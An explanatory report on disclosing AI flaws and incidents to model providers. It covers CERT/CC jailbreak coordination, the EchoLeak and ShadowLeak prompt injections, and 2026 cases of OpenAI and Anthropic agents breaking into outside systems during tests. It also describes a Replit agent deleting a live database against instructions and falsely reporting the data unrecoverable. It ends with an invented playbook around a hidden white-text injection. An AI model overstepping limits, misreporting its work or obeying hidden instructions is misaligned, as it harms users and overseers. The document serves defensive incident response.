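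This argument is partly right for the invoice. The accounts firm could have prevented the payment by limiting its tool to registered account numbers, and no change to the model would have been as reliable. But if 300 firms had each built a similar assistant, they would have 300 separate flaws under this approach, most of them in private software that nobody catalogues. The catalogue would not show that the assistants shared a model and that one attack worked on all of them.

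Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic recently received temporary authority to issue CVE numbers for flaws that their models discover in certain software. This could speed up the cataloguing of other companies' bugs, but it doesn't settle how anyone should catalogue a jailbreak of Claude or GPT.

### A flaw that many models share

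A 90-day disclosure deadline suits flaws that the vendor can fully repair. A model provider can block one version of an attack within weeks, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5 jailbreak, but its model may still be vulnerable to a reworded version. The deadline also works best when only one vendor is involved. If a hidden instruction in an invoice works against five companies' models, the first company to publish its fix may expose the other four. If all five wait for the slowest, deployers that could have switched off a payment tool on the first day hear nothing for months.

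*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a three-part remedy, which Stanford HAI summarizes in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Researchers would report AI flaws in a standard format and follow rules that forbid harming users and require respect for their privacy. Companies would protect people who test their models in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. A Disclosure Coordination Center would streamline communication among developers and keep a public record of known flaws and how developers responded.

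The coordination centre deals most directly with shared flaws. Ruth Appel, one of the lead authors, calls AI flaws "transferable" because a flaw in one system may also exist in others with similar training data or design. At the time, most people either emailed one developer, which might never act, or posted the attack on social media. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre calls the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" and says people share some jailbreaks with only one company, even though they might affect many.

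The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates disclosures among software companies and has tried the same approach with jailbreaks. On 16 December 2024, it notified OpenAI of a way to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards. Cullen, who wrote CERT/CC's public note, states that OpenAI has mitigated the flaw. In the statement he quotes, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was constantly working to make its models more robust, but didn't explain what it had changed or when. CERT/CC updated its entry for OpenAI on 30 January 2025, 45 days after notifying the company, and lists OpenAI's status as "unknown".

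A later CERT/CC note, also by Cullen, covers two jailbreaks that worked on services from several companies. CERT/CC notified DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, on 6 March 2025, and DeepSeek's statement is dated 27 March. The note lists DeepSeek's status as "not affected" for the first jailbreak and "unknown" for the second. It says various affected vendors changed their services to prevent the attack.

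These two notes are some evidence that an outside coordinator can get answers from competing AI companies within weeks, but weaker evidence that the companies fixed anything. An outsider can install and test a patch for ordinary software. If a hosted model refuses a repeated jailbreak, though, the provider may only have blocked that wording. CERT/CC's list of disclosure problems includes limited instrumentation, meaning that an analyst may be unable to attach the tools needed to observe a running system.

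### What has changed since the 2025 proposal

The proposal's most concrete result is a reporting tool. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some provision for coordinating with other organisations.

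Those eight included programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Companies may share more than outsiders can see, since members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities. But a person who reports a jailbreak will often not know whether the developer shared the report with anyone else.

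The forms also differed in their fields. One from MITRE had 53, while OpenAI's vulnerability form had seven. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, the version, the location and how the user reached the model, for example through an API or inside another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. A deployer should therefore add these details even if the form has no field for them.

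FLARE-AI is meant to replace several forms with one. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool doesn't accept reports of such material, because possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal, and instead directs the person to the authorities. Other reports have six required fields and up to 30 in all. The tool then produces a machine-readable file that the person can download or send to their choice of developers, government agencies and incident databases.

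The tool accepts incidents as well as flaws found in testing, so the accounts firm could describe the invoice once and send that description to several developers and CERT/CC. The firm would still need to redact the invoice first. Sending the form wouldn't oblige anyone to reply, and it wouldn't replace a report to a regulator.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists at CERT/CC review the reports they receive and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. CERT/CC is probably the closest equivalent to the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center, though it relies on people choosing to send it reports.

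Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws and pointed out confusing terms, but the team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster handling. They also leave for later the flaws that spread through a supply chain, such as when a company builds on another's API, as deployers usually do. They still call legal protection for good-faith researchers "essential", which suggests that this part of the 2025 proposal remains unfinished.

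### EchoLeak, from report to publication

Disclosure is simpler when a flaw appears in one company's product, as with EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security discovered.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and the flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. The fix took at least 90 days, counting from the last day of January to the first day of May. By the same method, publication came at least 121 days after the report.

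*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers and made the repair in its hosted service. Customers therefore had nothing to install. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, but Microsoft, the application vendor, made the fix, and the CVE number belongs to the application. It is less clear which part of the service Microsoft changed, which is why Ezell and colleagues wanted the change log.

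Microsoft was also the authority responsible for assigning vulnerability numbers for its own product. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. A deployer that immediately fixes only "critical" flaws would have acted on the first rating but not the second, though this flaw required no action from deployers.

Two similar flaws had comparable timelines. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a phishing email led the assistant to hide private data in a link. The finder discovered it in February 2024 and reported it, and Microsoft fixed it that July. In the ShadowLeak case, a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a user's inbox to an attacker. OpenAI, which made both the model and the product, fixed the flaw within about two months.

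| Flaw | Reported | Fix or answer | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Copilot flaw (*Trust No AI* (2024)) | February 2024 or soon after | Microsoft fixed it in July 2024 | Described in a paper by December 2024 |
| ChatGPT jailbreak | 16 December 2024 | OpenAI mitigated it; no date given | CERT/CC updated the entry on 30 January 2025 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 | Public in June 2025 |
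| Jailbreaks of several services, DeepSeek's part | 6 March 2025 | DeepSeek replied by 27 March 2025 | CERT/CC updated the entry on 25 April 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | June 2025 | OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledged the fix in September 2025 |

ShadowLeak also shows why a deployer may depend on the provider to detect an attack. The research agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

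### When the providers' own agents did the damage

The best-documented response times of 2026 come from incidents in which model providers were running their own agents, in tests or internal research, and the agents broke into other organisations' systems. No customer had deployed these agents, but the incidents are still useful to deployers because they show how quickly a provider recognised its own model's part and told the people affected.

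| Event | Access | Provider's discovery | Affected party told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link found on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | During evaluations dating back to April | — | — | 30 July |

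Hugging Face discovered and contained the intrusion before anyone told it who was responsible. By the time it published a disclosure on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what happened next. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

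Each company had part of the answer, and they matched the parts within a day of comparing evidence. They had been in touch three days earlier but hadn't made the connection. An organisation that finds an unknown AI agent in its systems could reasonably send the large providers a list of server names and stolen credentials straight away and ask whether they recognise any.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack nine days after it began and about one day after the alert of 19 July. Tom's Hardware counts ten days, which fits the date of OpenAI's public announcement, 21 July. But OpenAI had earlier signs that its agents were misbehaving. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of evaluation, and the on-call staff advised no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that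 system offline, added new restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of what the agents were doing, particularly their messages to one another. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI had its own monitoring tools, full access to its logs and a team on call, so a deployer with much less information should not expect to recognise a model failure more quickly.

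**The Australian Medicare portal** incident took far longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

The agent gained access early on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI emailed the government 83 days later, on 10 September, Australian time. A count of 84 days mixes the American date of the access with the Australian date of the email. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to 18 July, which conflicts with the tabled papers.

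OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after the access, so at least 29 of the 83 days passed between that record and the email. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that it found the activity through a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. That review covered billions of agent runs, which plausibly explains much of the delay before OpenAI recorded the incident, but not the delay afterwards. OpenAI requires its own suppliers to report even a suspected security incident within 48 hours.

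OpenAI sent the email at 2.42am to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had done and offered a briefing. The agency's security team saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Staff began validating the report on Monday 14 September, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and took the portal offline at 6pm that day, more than five days after the email arrived.

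Until a call with OpenAI's security team on 22 September, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done, according to KBIA. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, 14 days after the email and 97 days after the access. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable.

Some of the delay was on the government's side. The email went unread for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident only after nine days. Services Australia's security chief also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. But a phone call to a named person, stating that OpenAI's own agent had broken in, would probably have gotten a faster response than a tip in a public inbox. Deployers have the same problem reporting to a provider when its support channel files their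 incident as a routine complaint.

In September OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. News reports quoted in the tabled emails said that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If those periods start only once OpenAI has classified an incident, they would not limit how long classification takes.

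In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the earliest of the misconfigured tests to April and Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July, at least three months later. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and the Medicare review also followed the Hugging Face attack, so one public incident may have led providers to look for others they had missed.

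### When a coding agent deletes a customer's data

The Replit case is closer to a deployer's position because Replit sells a coding agent built on other companies' models. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

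Lemkin described the deletion in posts on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there within days. He called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised an investigation. He also announced that Replit would separate customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not damage live data.

The exchange was between Lemkin, the customer, and Replit, the application vendor, and did not include the maker of the underlying model. Replit was probably the right first contact, because it ran the agent, held the backups and could change what the agent was able to access. Its new separation of databases should work whichever model the agent uses. But the model's maker might have been able to tell whether agents built by its other customers were also ignoring instructions to stop, which Replit could not have learned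 from its own logs.

Lemkin's case is a poor guide to how long other customers wait. He had a large audience, and his complaint embarrassed the company in public. An unknown customer who reported the same loss through a support form might have waited much longer or received a different answer.

### How selective is the public record?

These cases became public for different reasons. Security companies publish flaws such as EchoLeak partly to show what their researchers can do. Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its own platform. The detailed Medicare dates are available because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the papers. A deployer that suffers a loss outsiders haven't noticed usually has no such reason to publish, and may have good reasons to keep it from customers and competitors.

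The gaps could make the published cases look slower or faster than is typical. They would look slower if providers never write about the problems they fix in an afternoon, and faster if unanswered reports are left out because they have no response time. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute that runs CERT/CC, told Carnegie Mellon University that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported. Longpre has said that some researchers keep flaws secret because they fear the consequences.

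*Disclosures*, a running count published by the security company Mindgard, lists 156 vulnerabilities that the company has reported to 24 vendors since mid-2025. The vendors accepted 132 of them, and Mindgard has confirmed fixes for 98, or 63% of the total. Some of the other 58 may still be within the normal disclosure period. The count also includes flaws in ordinary software for running models, and Mindgard uses it to advertise its products, so the 63% can't be read as the success rate for reporting a prompt injection.

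None of the dated cases runs from a deployer's report of an injection to the model provider's answer. Anthropic's server faults of 2025 come closest, since they affected paying customers and Anthropic published the dates. The last fix came 44 days after the first fault, but Anthropic's account does not include how long customers who complained waited for a reply.

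## How would a response that includes the provider run, hour by hour?

In this invented case, an online camping gear shop in Dublin uses a support agent built on a foundation model to answer customers' emails. The agent can look up orders, send email and issue refunds. The shop buys the model through a cloud platform that doesn't store the traffic or share it with the model provider, as Amazon does with some Claude models. The shop therefore keeps its own logs.

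At 9:12am on Tuesday 1 December, the agent reads an email asking about a late delivery. Below the question, the email contains instructions in white text on a white background to look up another customer's order, send her details to a "claims department" and refund the order to a new bank account. The agent follows them, sending out her name, home address, phone number and order history, and refunding €640. At 10:05 a finance clerk notices that the refund went to a different account from the one used to pay for the order.

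The table shows the shop's response. The times are illustrative, except for the legal deadline.

| Time | Step | Who decides | Information needed | If neither the platform nor the provider answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 10:10 | Disable tools and credentials | Duty supervisor | Where the switches are and which credentials the agent holds | No effect |
| Tue 10:20 | Record the GDPR deadline | Privacy lead | Proof that personal data left | The deadline is still Friday 10:20 |
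| Tue 10:30 | Preserve evidence | Engineer | Which records expire first | The shop relies on its own logs |
| Tue 11:15 | Make a first diagnosis | Engineer | Full input, tool requests, replays | The shop records what it can't explain as unknown |
| Tue 12:15 | Decide whether to call | Incident commander | The criteria below | No effect |
| Tue 12:30 | Send the report | Incident commander | Contact card, redacted files | Chase at 16:30, then try other channels on Wednesday |
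| Tue 14:00 | Switch to the fallback model | Head of customer service | The fallback's test results | The shop switches anyway |
| Thu 15:00 | Notify the data protection authority | Privacy lead | The facts so far | The notice says that an answer is outstanding |
| Mon 7 Dec | Restore the tools | Incident commander | Tests of the new limits | The shop relies on its own limits |
| Mon 21 Dec | Close the case | Incident commander and privacy lead | Results of the watch period | The shop closes it with a question unanswered |

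### The first two hours

The duty supervisor switches off the refund and email tools and revokes the agent's credentials for the payment and mail systems. The shop agreed in advance that whoever is on duty may do this without asking permission. The clerk phones the bank to try to stop the refund. If this turns out to be a false alarm, staff will have issued refunds by hand for an hour. Microsoft likewise argues that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal.

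Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends having at least one containment action that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause. An example table from CoSAI gives the incident commander ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. Neither target would have saved the €640, because the agent had finished almost as soon as it opened the email, but a fast halt protects the next customer.

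Microsoft also tells responders to contain an incident before investigating it. The supervisor contains this one first, but leaves the email and the agent's memory untouched until the engineer has copied them.

At 10:20 the supervisor finds the customer's details in the sent mail. The shop now knows that personal data has leaked, so it has until 10:20 on Friday to notify the data protection authority. The attacker could use the order history to pose as the shop, so the privacy lead decides to phone the customer that afternoon.

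Other organisations could have earlier deadlines. An energy company whose service was severely disrupted would have to send a first warning under NIS2 by 10:20 on Wednesday. A bank that classified the incident as major at 1pm on Tuesday would have until 5pm that day to report it under DORA. A US-listed company that judged the incident material on Tuesday would have to tell investors by the following Monday.

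The engineer first copies the agent's working memory, which will disappear soonest because the shop's software clears it every night. She then copies the original email, the model's inputs and outputs, and the tool calls, and suspends automatic deletion of the logs. Where to find these records depends on the product. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes a June 2026 guide to reconstructing events in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services.

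Her first diagnosis takes an hour. The model's own requests contain the outside address and the new bank account, so the shop's software did not alter them. With the tools disconnected, the agent follows the hidden instructions in 9 of 50 replays, and in none of 50 once she removes the white text. The same text is also in two other emails from that morning, which the agent had answered normally. She doesn't know whether the platform or the provider changed anything recently, and records that as unknown.

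### Deciding whether to call

The incident commander uses criteria that the shop wrote beforehand. A row applies if any one of its conditions is met, and the commander follows the most urgent row that applies.

| When to call | Conditions |
|---|---|
| At once, before any diagnosis | The harm is continuing and the deployer can't stop it; the tool ran on the platform's or provider's servers; someone has stolen a key to the model account; the only evidence is with another company and may expire within a day; someone may be in physical danger |
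| Within a day | An attack got through and other customers could receive it; the failure began although the deployer had changed nothing; a legal report needs a fact that only the provider or platform has |
| Not at all | The deployer's own software altered a correct request; an existing control stopped a familiar attack; an isolated error did no harm and does not recur in replays |

The shop should still log incidents in the last row, since a sudden rise in their number would itself be a reason to call.

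The poisoned email falls in the middle row. The tools are off and the shop has its own logs, so it doesn't need a quick answer to keep itself safe. But other shops may be receiving the same text, and the files are ready, so the commander reports it straight away. If the agent had sent the email through a tool on the platform's servers, she would have called at 10:20, because she could have learned only from the platform what else had been sent.

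She finds the right channels on a contact card. The Isle of Man government's cyber security centre, CSC, recommends keeping contact lists that include vendors and, where relevant, the regulator. A card for a foundation model also needs the details that a support agent will ask for:

| Field | What the shop writes on the card |
|---|---|
| System | Customer support agent; name and phone number of its owner |
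| Model | Exact snapshot name, platform and region |
| Account | Account number, and where the logs show request identifiers |
| First contact | The platform's support form, the severity level to select, its hours and promised response time |
| Second contact | Account manager and night cover, or "none" |
| Model provider | One channel for model behaviour, one for security flaws, and the encryption key |
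| Formal notices | The address given in the contract |
| Stored records | Who keeps the traffic, and for how long |
| Permitted contents | Attack text and redacted logs, but no customer records |
| Authorised senders | Incident commander and a deputy |
| Fallback | Name of the model and date of its last test |
| Last check of this card | Date of the last test case, and how long a person took to reply |

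The shop keeps a printed copy, because an incident may take its email offline.

The first message goes to the platform, which owes the shop support. It can be short:

> **Subject: Hidden instructions in an email caused a data leak and a false refund (our case 114)**
>
> At 09:12 UTC on 1 December, our support agent followed hidden instructions in an incoming email. It sent one customer's details to an outside address and refunded €640. We disabled both tools at 10:10. The agent followed the instructions in 9 of 50 replays. We don't know whether your other customers have received this text. We have attached the attack text, the snapshot name and region, request identifiers, redacted tool calls and replay results. Please do not open the attack text with an AI assistant that has tools. Please send us a case number and a named contact by 16:30 today. Did the model, its filters or your servers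 change after 29 November? Please preserve any records for these requests, check for the same text where you lawfully can, and forward the attack text to the model provider. Customers rely on this service for delivery questions, so please phone us before suspending it.

The commander also sends the attack text, the snapshot name and the replay results directly to the model provider. At 4:30pm she follows up with the platform, quoting the case number. If nobody has replied by Wednesday lunchtime, she tries the remaining channels on the card once and sends the attack text to CERT/CC, the outside coordinator that might warn others. After that, she stops using staff time to seek a reply.

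### Switching to a fallback model

A fallback model is a second model that the deployer has already tested on the same job. By early afternoon the shop has a queue of customers asking where their parcels are, and the agent can't answer them without looking up orders.

The engineer runs the attack 50 times on the fallback, and it succeeds twice. That is probably better than the original model's nine, but still far too often for an agent that issues refunds. The head of customer service therefore deploys the fallback with access only to order lookup, and staff read each reply it drafts before sending it. If the fallback had done no better than the original, the shop could have kept the original model under the same restrictions.

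The shop has to do most of the work of preparing a fallback before the incident. It might run 200 old customer emails through the fallback whenever the agent's instructions change, to check that the answers are good enough and that it fills in the tool requests correctly. The shop also needs a contract and suitable retention settings before it sends customers' emails to another company.

The choice of fallback depends on which failure the shop wants to prepare for. A second model on the same platform helps if the first model is at fault or its maker withdraws it. The same model on another platform helps if the first platform has an outage or suspends the shop's account. To cover both cases, the shop would need another provider's model through a separate account, which means testing and paying for two services. A small shop may do better to have its staff answer emails for a day.

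### Verifying the fix and closing the case

Microsoft divides remediation into three stages. Within the first hour, responders block known bad inputs. Over the next 24 hours, they extend the block to related attacks, and then they repair the cause, which takes longer. Microsoft considers block lists a "losing proposition" as a permanent solution because attackers adapt.

The shop blocks the exact text on Tuesday and adds a filter for invisible text on Wednesday. It then builds three limits into its own software. Refunds can go only to the original payment method, the agent can email only the address on the order, and a lookup returns only orders placed from the sender's address. Senders can fake an address, so the email limit has to hold even when the lookup limit fails.

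The engineer tests the limits and the model separately. First she writes the malicious refund request by hand and sends it straight to the payment software, which should reject it. This code gives the same result each time, so she can learn a good deal from a few dozen varied requests. Then she replays the original email and many rewordings through the model to see how often it still attempts the transfer. The model gets its tools back only if the limits pass, even if it does well in its own test.

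On Monday the shop restores the email tool and the refund tool, with a member of staff approving each refund payment. CSC advises re-enabling features gradually with stronger controls. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with explicit criteria for ending it. The shop chooses two weeks and will close the case if nothing gets past the limits, staff have reviewed every blocked request, and the data protection authority has no open questions. CoSAI suggests holding the review meeting within one to two weeks of resolution, so the shop meets on 14 December.

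If the platform replies on 9 December that it has improved its filters, the engineer reruns her replays before the shop relaxes anything. If the platform never replies, the shop still closes the case on 21 December and notes that it doesn't know whether the service changed in the days before the attack.

### A jailbreak with no data loss

Suppose a customer asks the same agent for help with a thriller and so gets it to explain how to build a firebomb. The agent uses no tools and reveals nobody's data.

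The supervisor has no tool to disable, so she suspends the customer's conversation. She saves all of it because the request may have built up over many messages. If the customer seems likely to use the instructions, she calls the police at once, and the commander contacts the platform and the model provider. Otherwise, the commander reports the jailbreak within a day. If the agent had only sworn or written a rude poem, she wouldn't call anyone.

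The provider matters more here than in the email case because the customer bypassed the provider's safeguards. The shop can only work around the weakness, for instance with a filter that limits the agent to orders and camping gear. The report may also need to go through a different channel. Microsoft, for example, rates a prompt injection by its security impact and assesses content problems separately. The commander should describe the harmful output in the first line of the report so that the provider's staff can route it correctly.

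No reporting deadline applies to the shop. A fallback model is worth trying only if the jailbreak works less well on it. If the provider doesn't answer, the shop keeps its filter, tests it with reworded versions of the request and closes the case after the watch period. Reading such conversations all day can also harm investigators, and Microsoft recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks.

### A harmful tool call with no attacker

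In another version, a customer's email contains no hidden text and asks for a refund because a delivery van broke down. The agent refunds all 180 orders on the van, at a cost of €31,000, although most of the parcels arrive the next day.

The supervisor still disables the refund tool first. The engineer then starts by checking recent changes. If a colleague rewrote the refund tool's description that morning and the failure disappears when the engineer restores the old wording, the shop can fix the cause itself and has little reason to call. If nobody at the shop changed anything but similar errors began on Sunday, the commander calls within a day. She has no attack text to send, so she mainly asks what changed on the platform or at the provider, and includes examples from before and after Sunday.

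An older snapshot may be the best fallback here, unless the platform's servers are at fault. If neither company answers, the shop can compare snapshots on its own and cap the number of refunds the agent may issue from one email.

The wrong refunds may have left false entries in customers' records. This isn't a leak, but the privacy lead should assess it and note it internally. Blaming the model won't necessarily protect the shop from customers' claims. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot contradicted its policy.

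### Lawyers, blame and small customers

A company's lawyer may object to sending the provider anything. In many countries, legal privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and its lawyer out of court, and a company can lose that protection by sharing its lawyer's analysis with a supplier. The shop can keep the lawyer's file on who is liable separate from a factual record of times, identifiers, attack text and test results, and send the provider only the factual record. The facts in it are usually not privileged anyway, but a court could still see what the shop wrote, so the message should not speculate about fault.

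The shop may also have promised its customers or partners to keep their data confidential. CoSAI notes that the work of anonymising data often discourages organisations from sharing information about attacks. The lawyer can approve the message template and redaction rules in advance, so nobody has to wait for her during an incident. She should still review any message that admits a breach of contract or names a person.

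The provider also has an interest in blaming the deployer's configuration. CoSAI describes a cycle of blame in which the cloud platform then blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. In the shop's case, all three would be partly right, since a refund tool that pays any bank account is badly designed whichever model uses it.

The shop therefore asks for facts that only the other companies have, such as whether the service changed, and leaves fault for later. Its engineer runs her replays before the shop sends the message, and keeps a dated copy. If the provider then blames the tool description, she can change it and rerun the test. The shop's tests aren't neutral, though, and they won't settle a dispute about money. For a large loss, both sides may need an outside investigator.

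The plan also has to work for a customer with no account manager, which probably describes most small deployers. Such a customer should expect little help from the call and limit the time it takes. The report takes perhaps 15 minutes if the card and the template are ready, and the customer recovers just as fast if nobody reads it. If the customer can take only one precaution, it should build the switch that turns off the tools.

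### Rehearsing the plan

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. The shop could run one based on the poisoned email in 90 minutes or less. One person plays both the platform and the provider, and hands out their replies on cards. At "11:30" the platform asks for information it already has. At "14:00" it suspends the account. In a second round, neither replies, and the team has to meet Friday's deadline without help. Later sessions can use the jailbreak and the mistaken refunds. CSC suggests exercises on prompt injection, data disclosure and a compromised connector (the software that links an AI tool to other systems).

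Some parts need a real test. The supervisor should switch off the tools in a test copy of the system while someone times her. The engineer should find the request identifier for a call made the week before, and the commander should quote it in a test support case. The shop can write the results on the contact card.

Microsoft sets a minimum of one AI exercise a year, while CoSAI recommends one every quarter. CoSAI's later framework also calls for testing the off switch on the most autonomous agents every month or after each deployment. Quarterly exercises are a lot of work for a small company. It would probably get most of the benefit from an annual exercise and a test of the switch after every software release.

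Model providers have taken part in at least one larger exercise. In June 2024, the US cyber defence agency CISA ran a four-hour exercise with more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies at a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services took part. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, but it has since published one for the first exercise.

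A second series of exercises came closer to the shop's situation. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their own systems. Microsoft and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the exercises, which CISA says helped refine the playbook. One aim was to examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, but CISA's summary gives no response times, so it can't show whether operators reached their model providers any faster afterwards.

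Providers rehearse on their own too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises. The statement doesn't mention customers. A large deployer could ask its platform or provider to send someone to its next exercise, and a small one could at least ask which channel their staff would prefer it to use in an incident.
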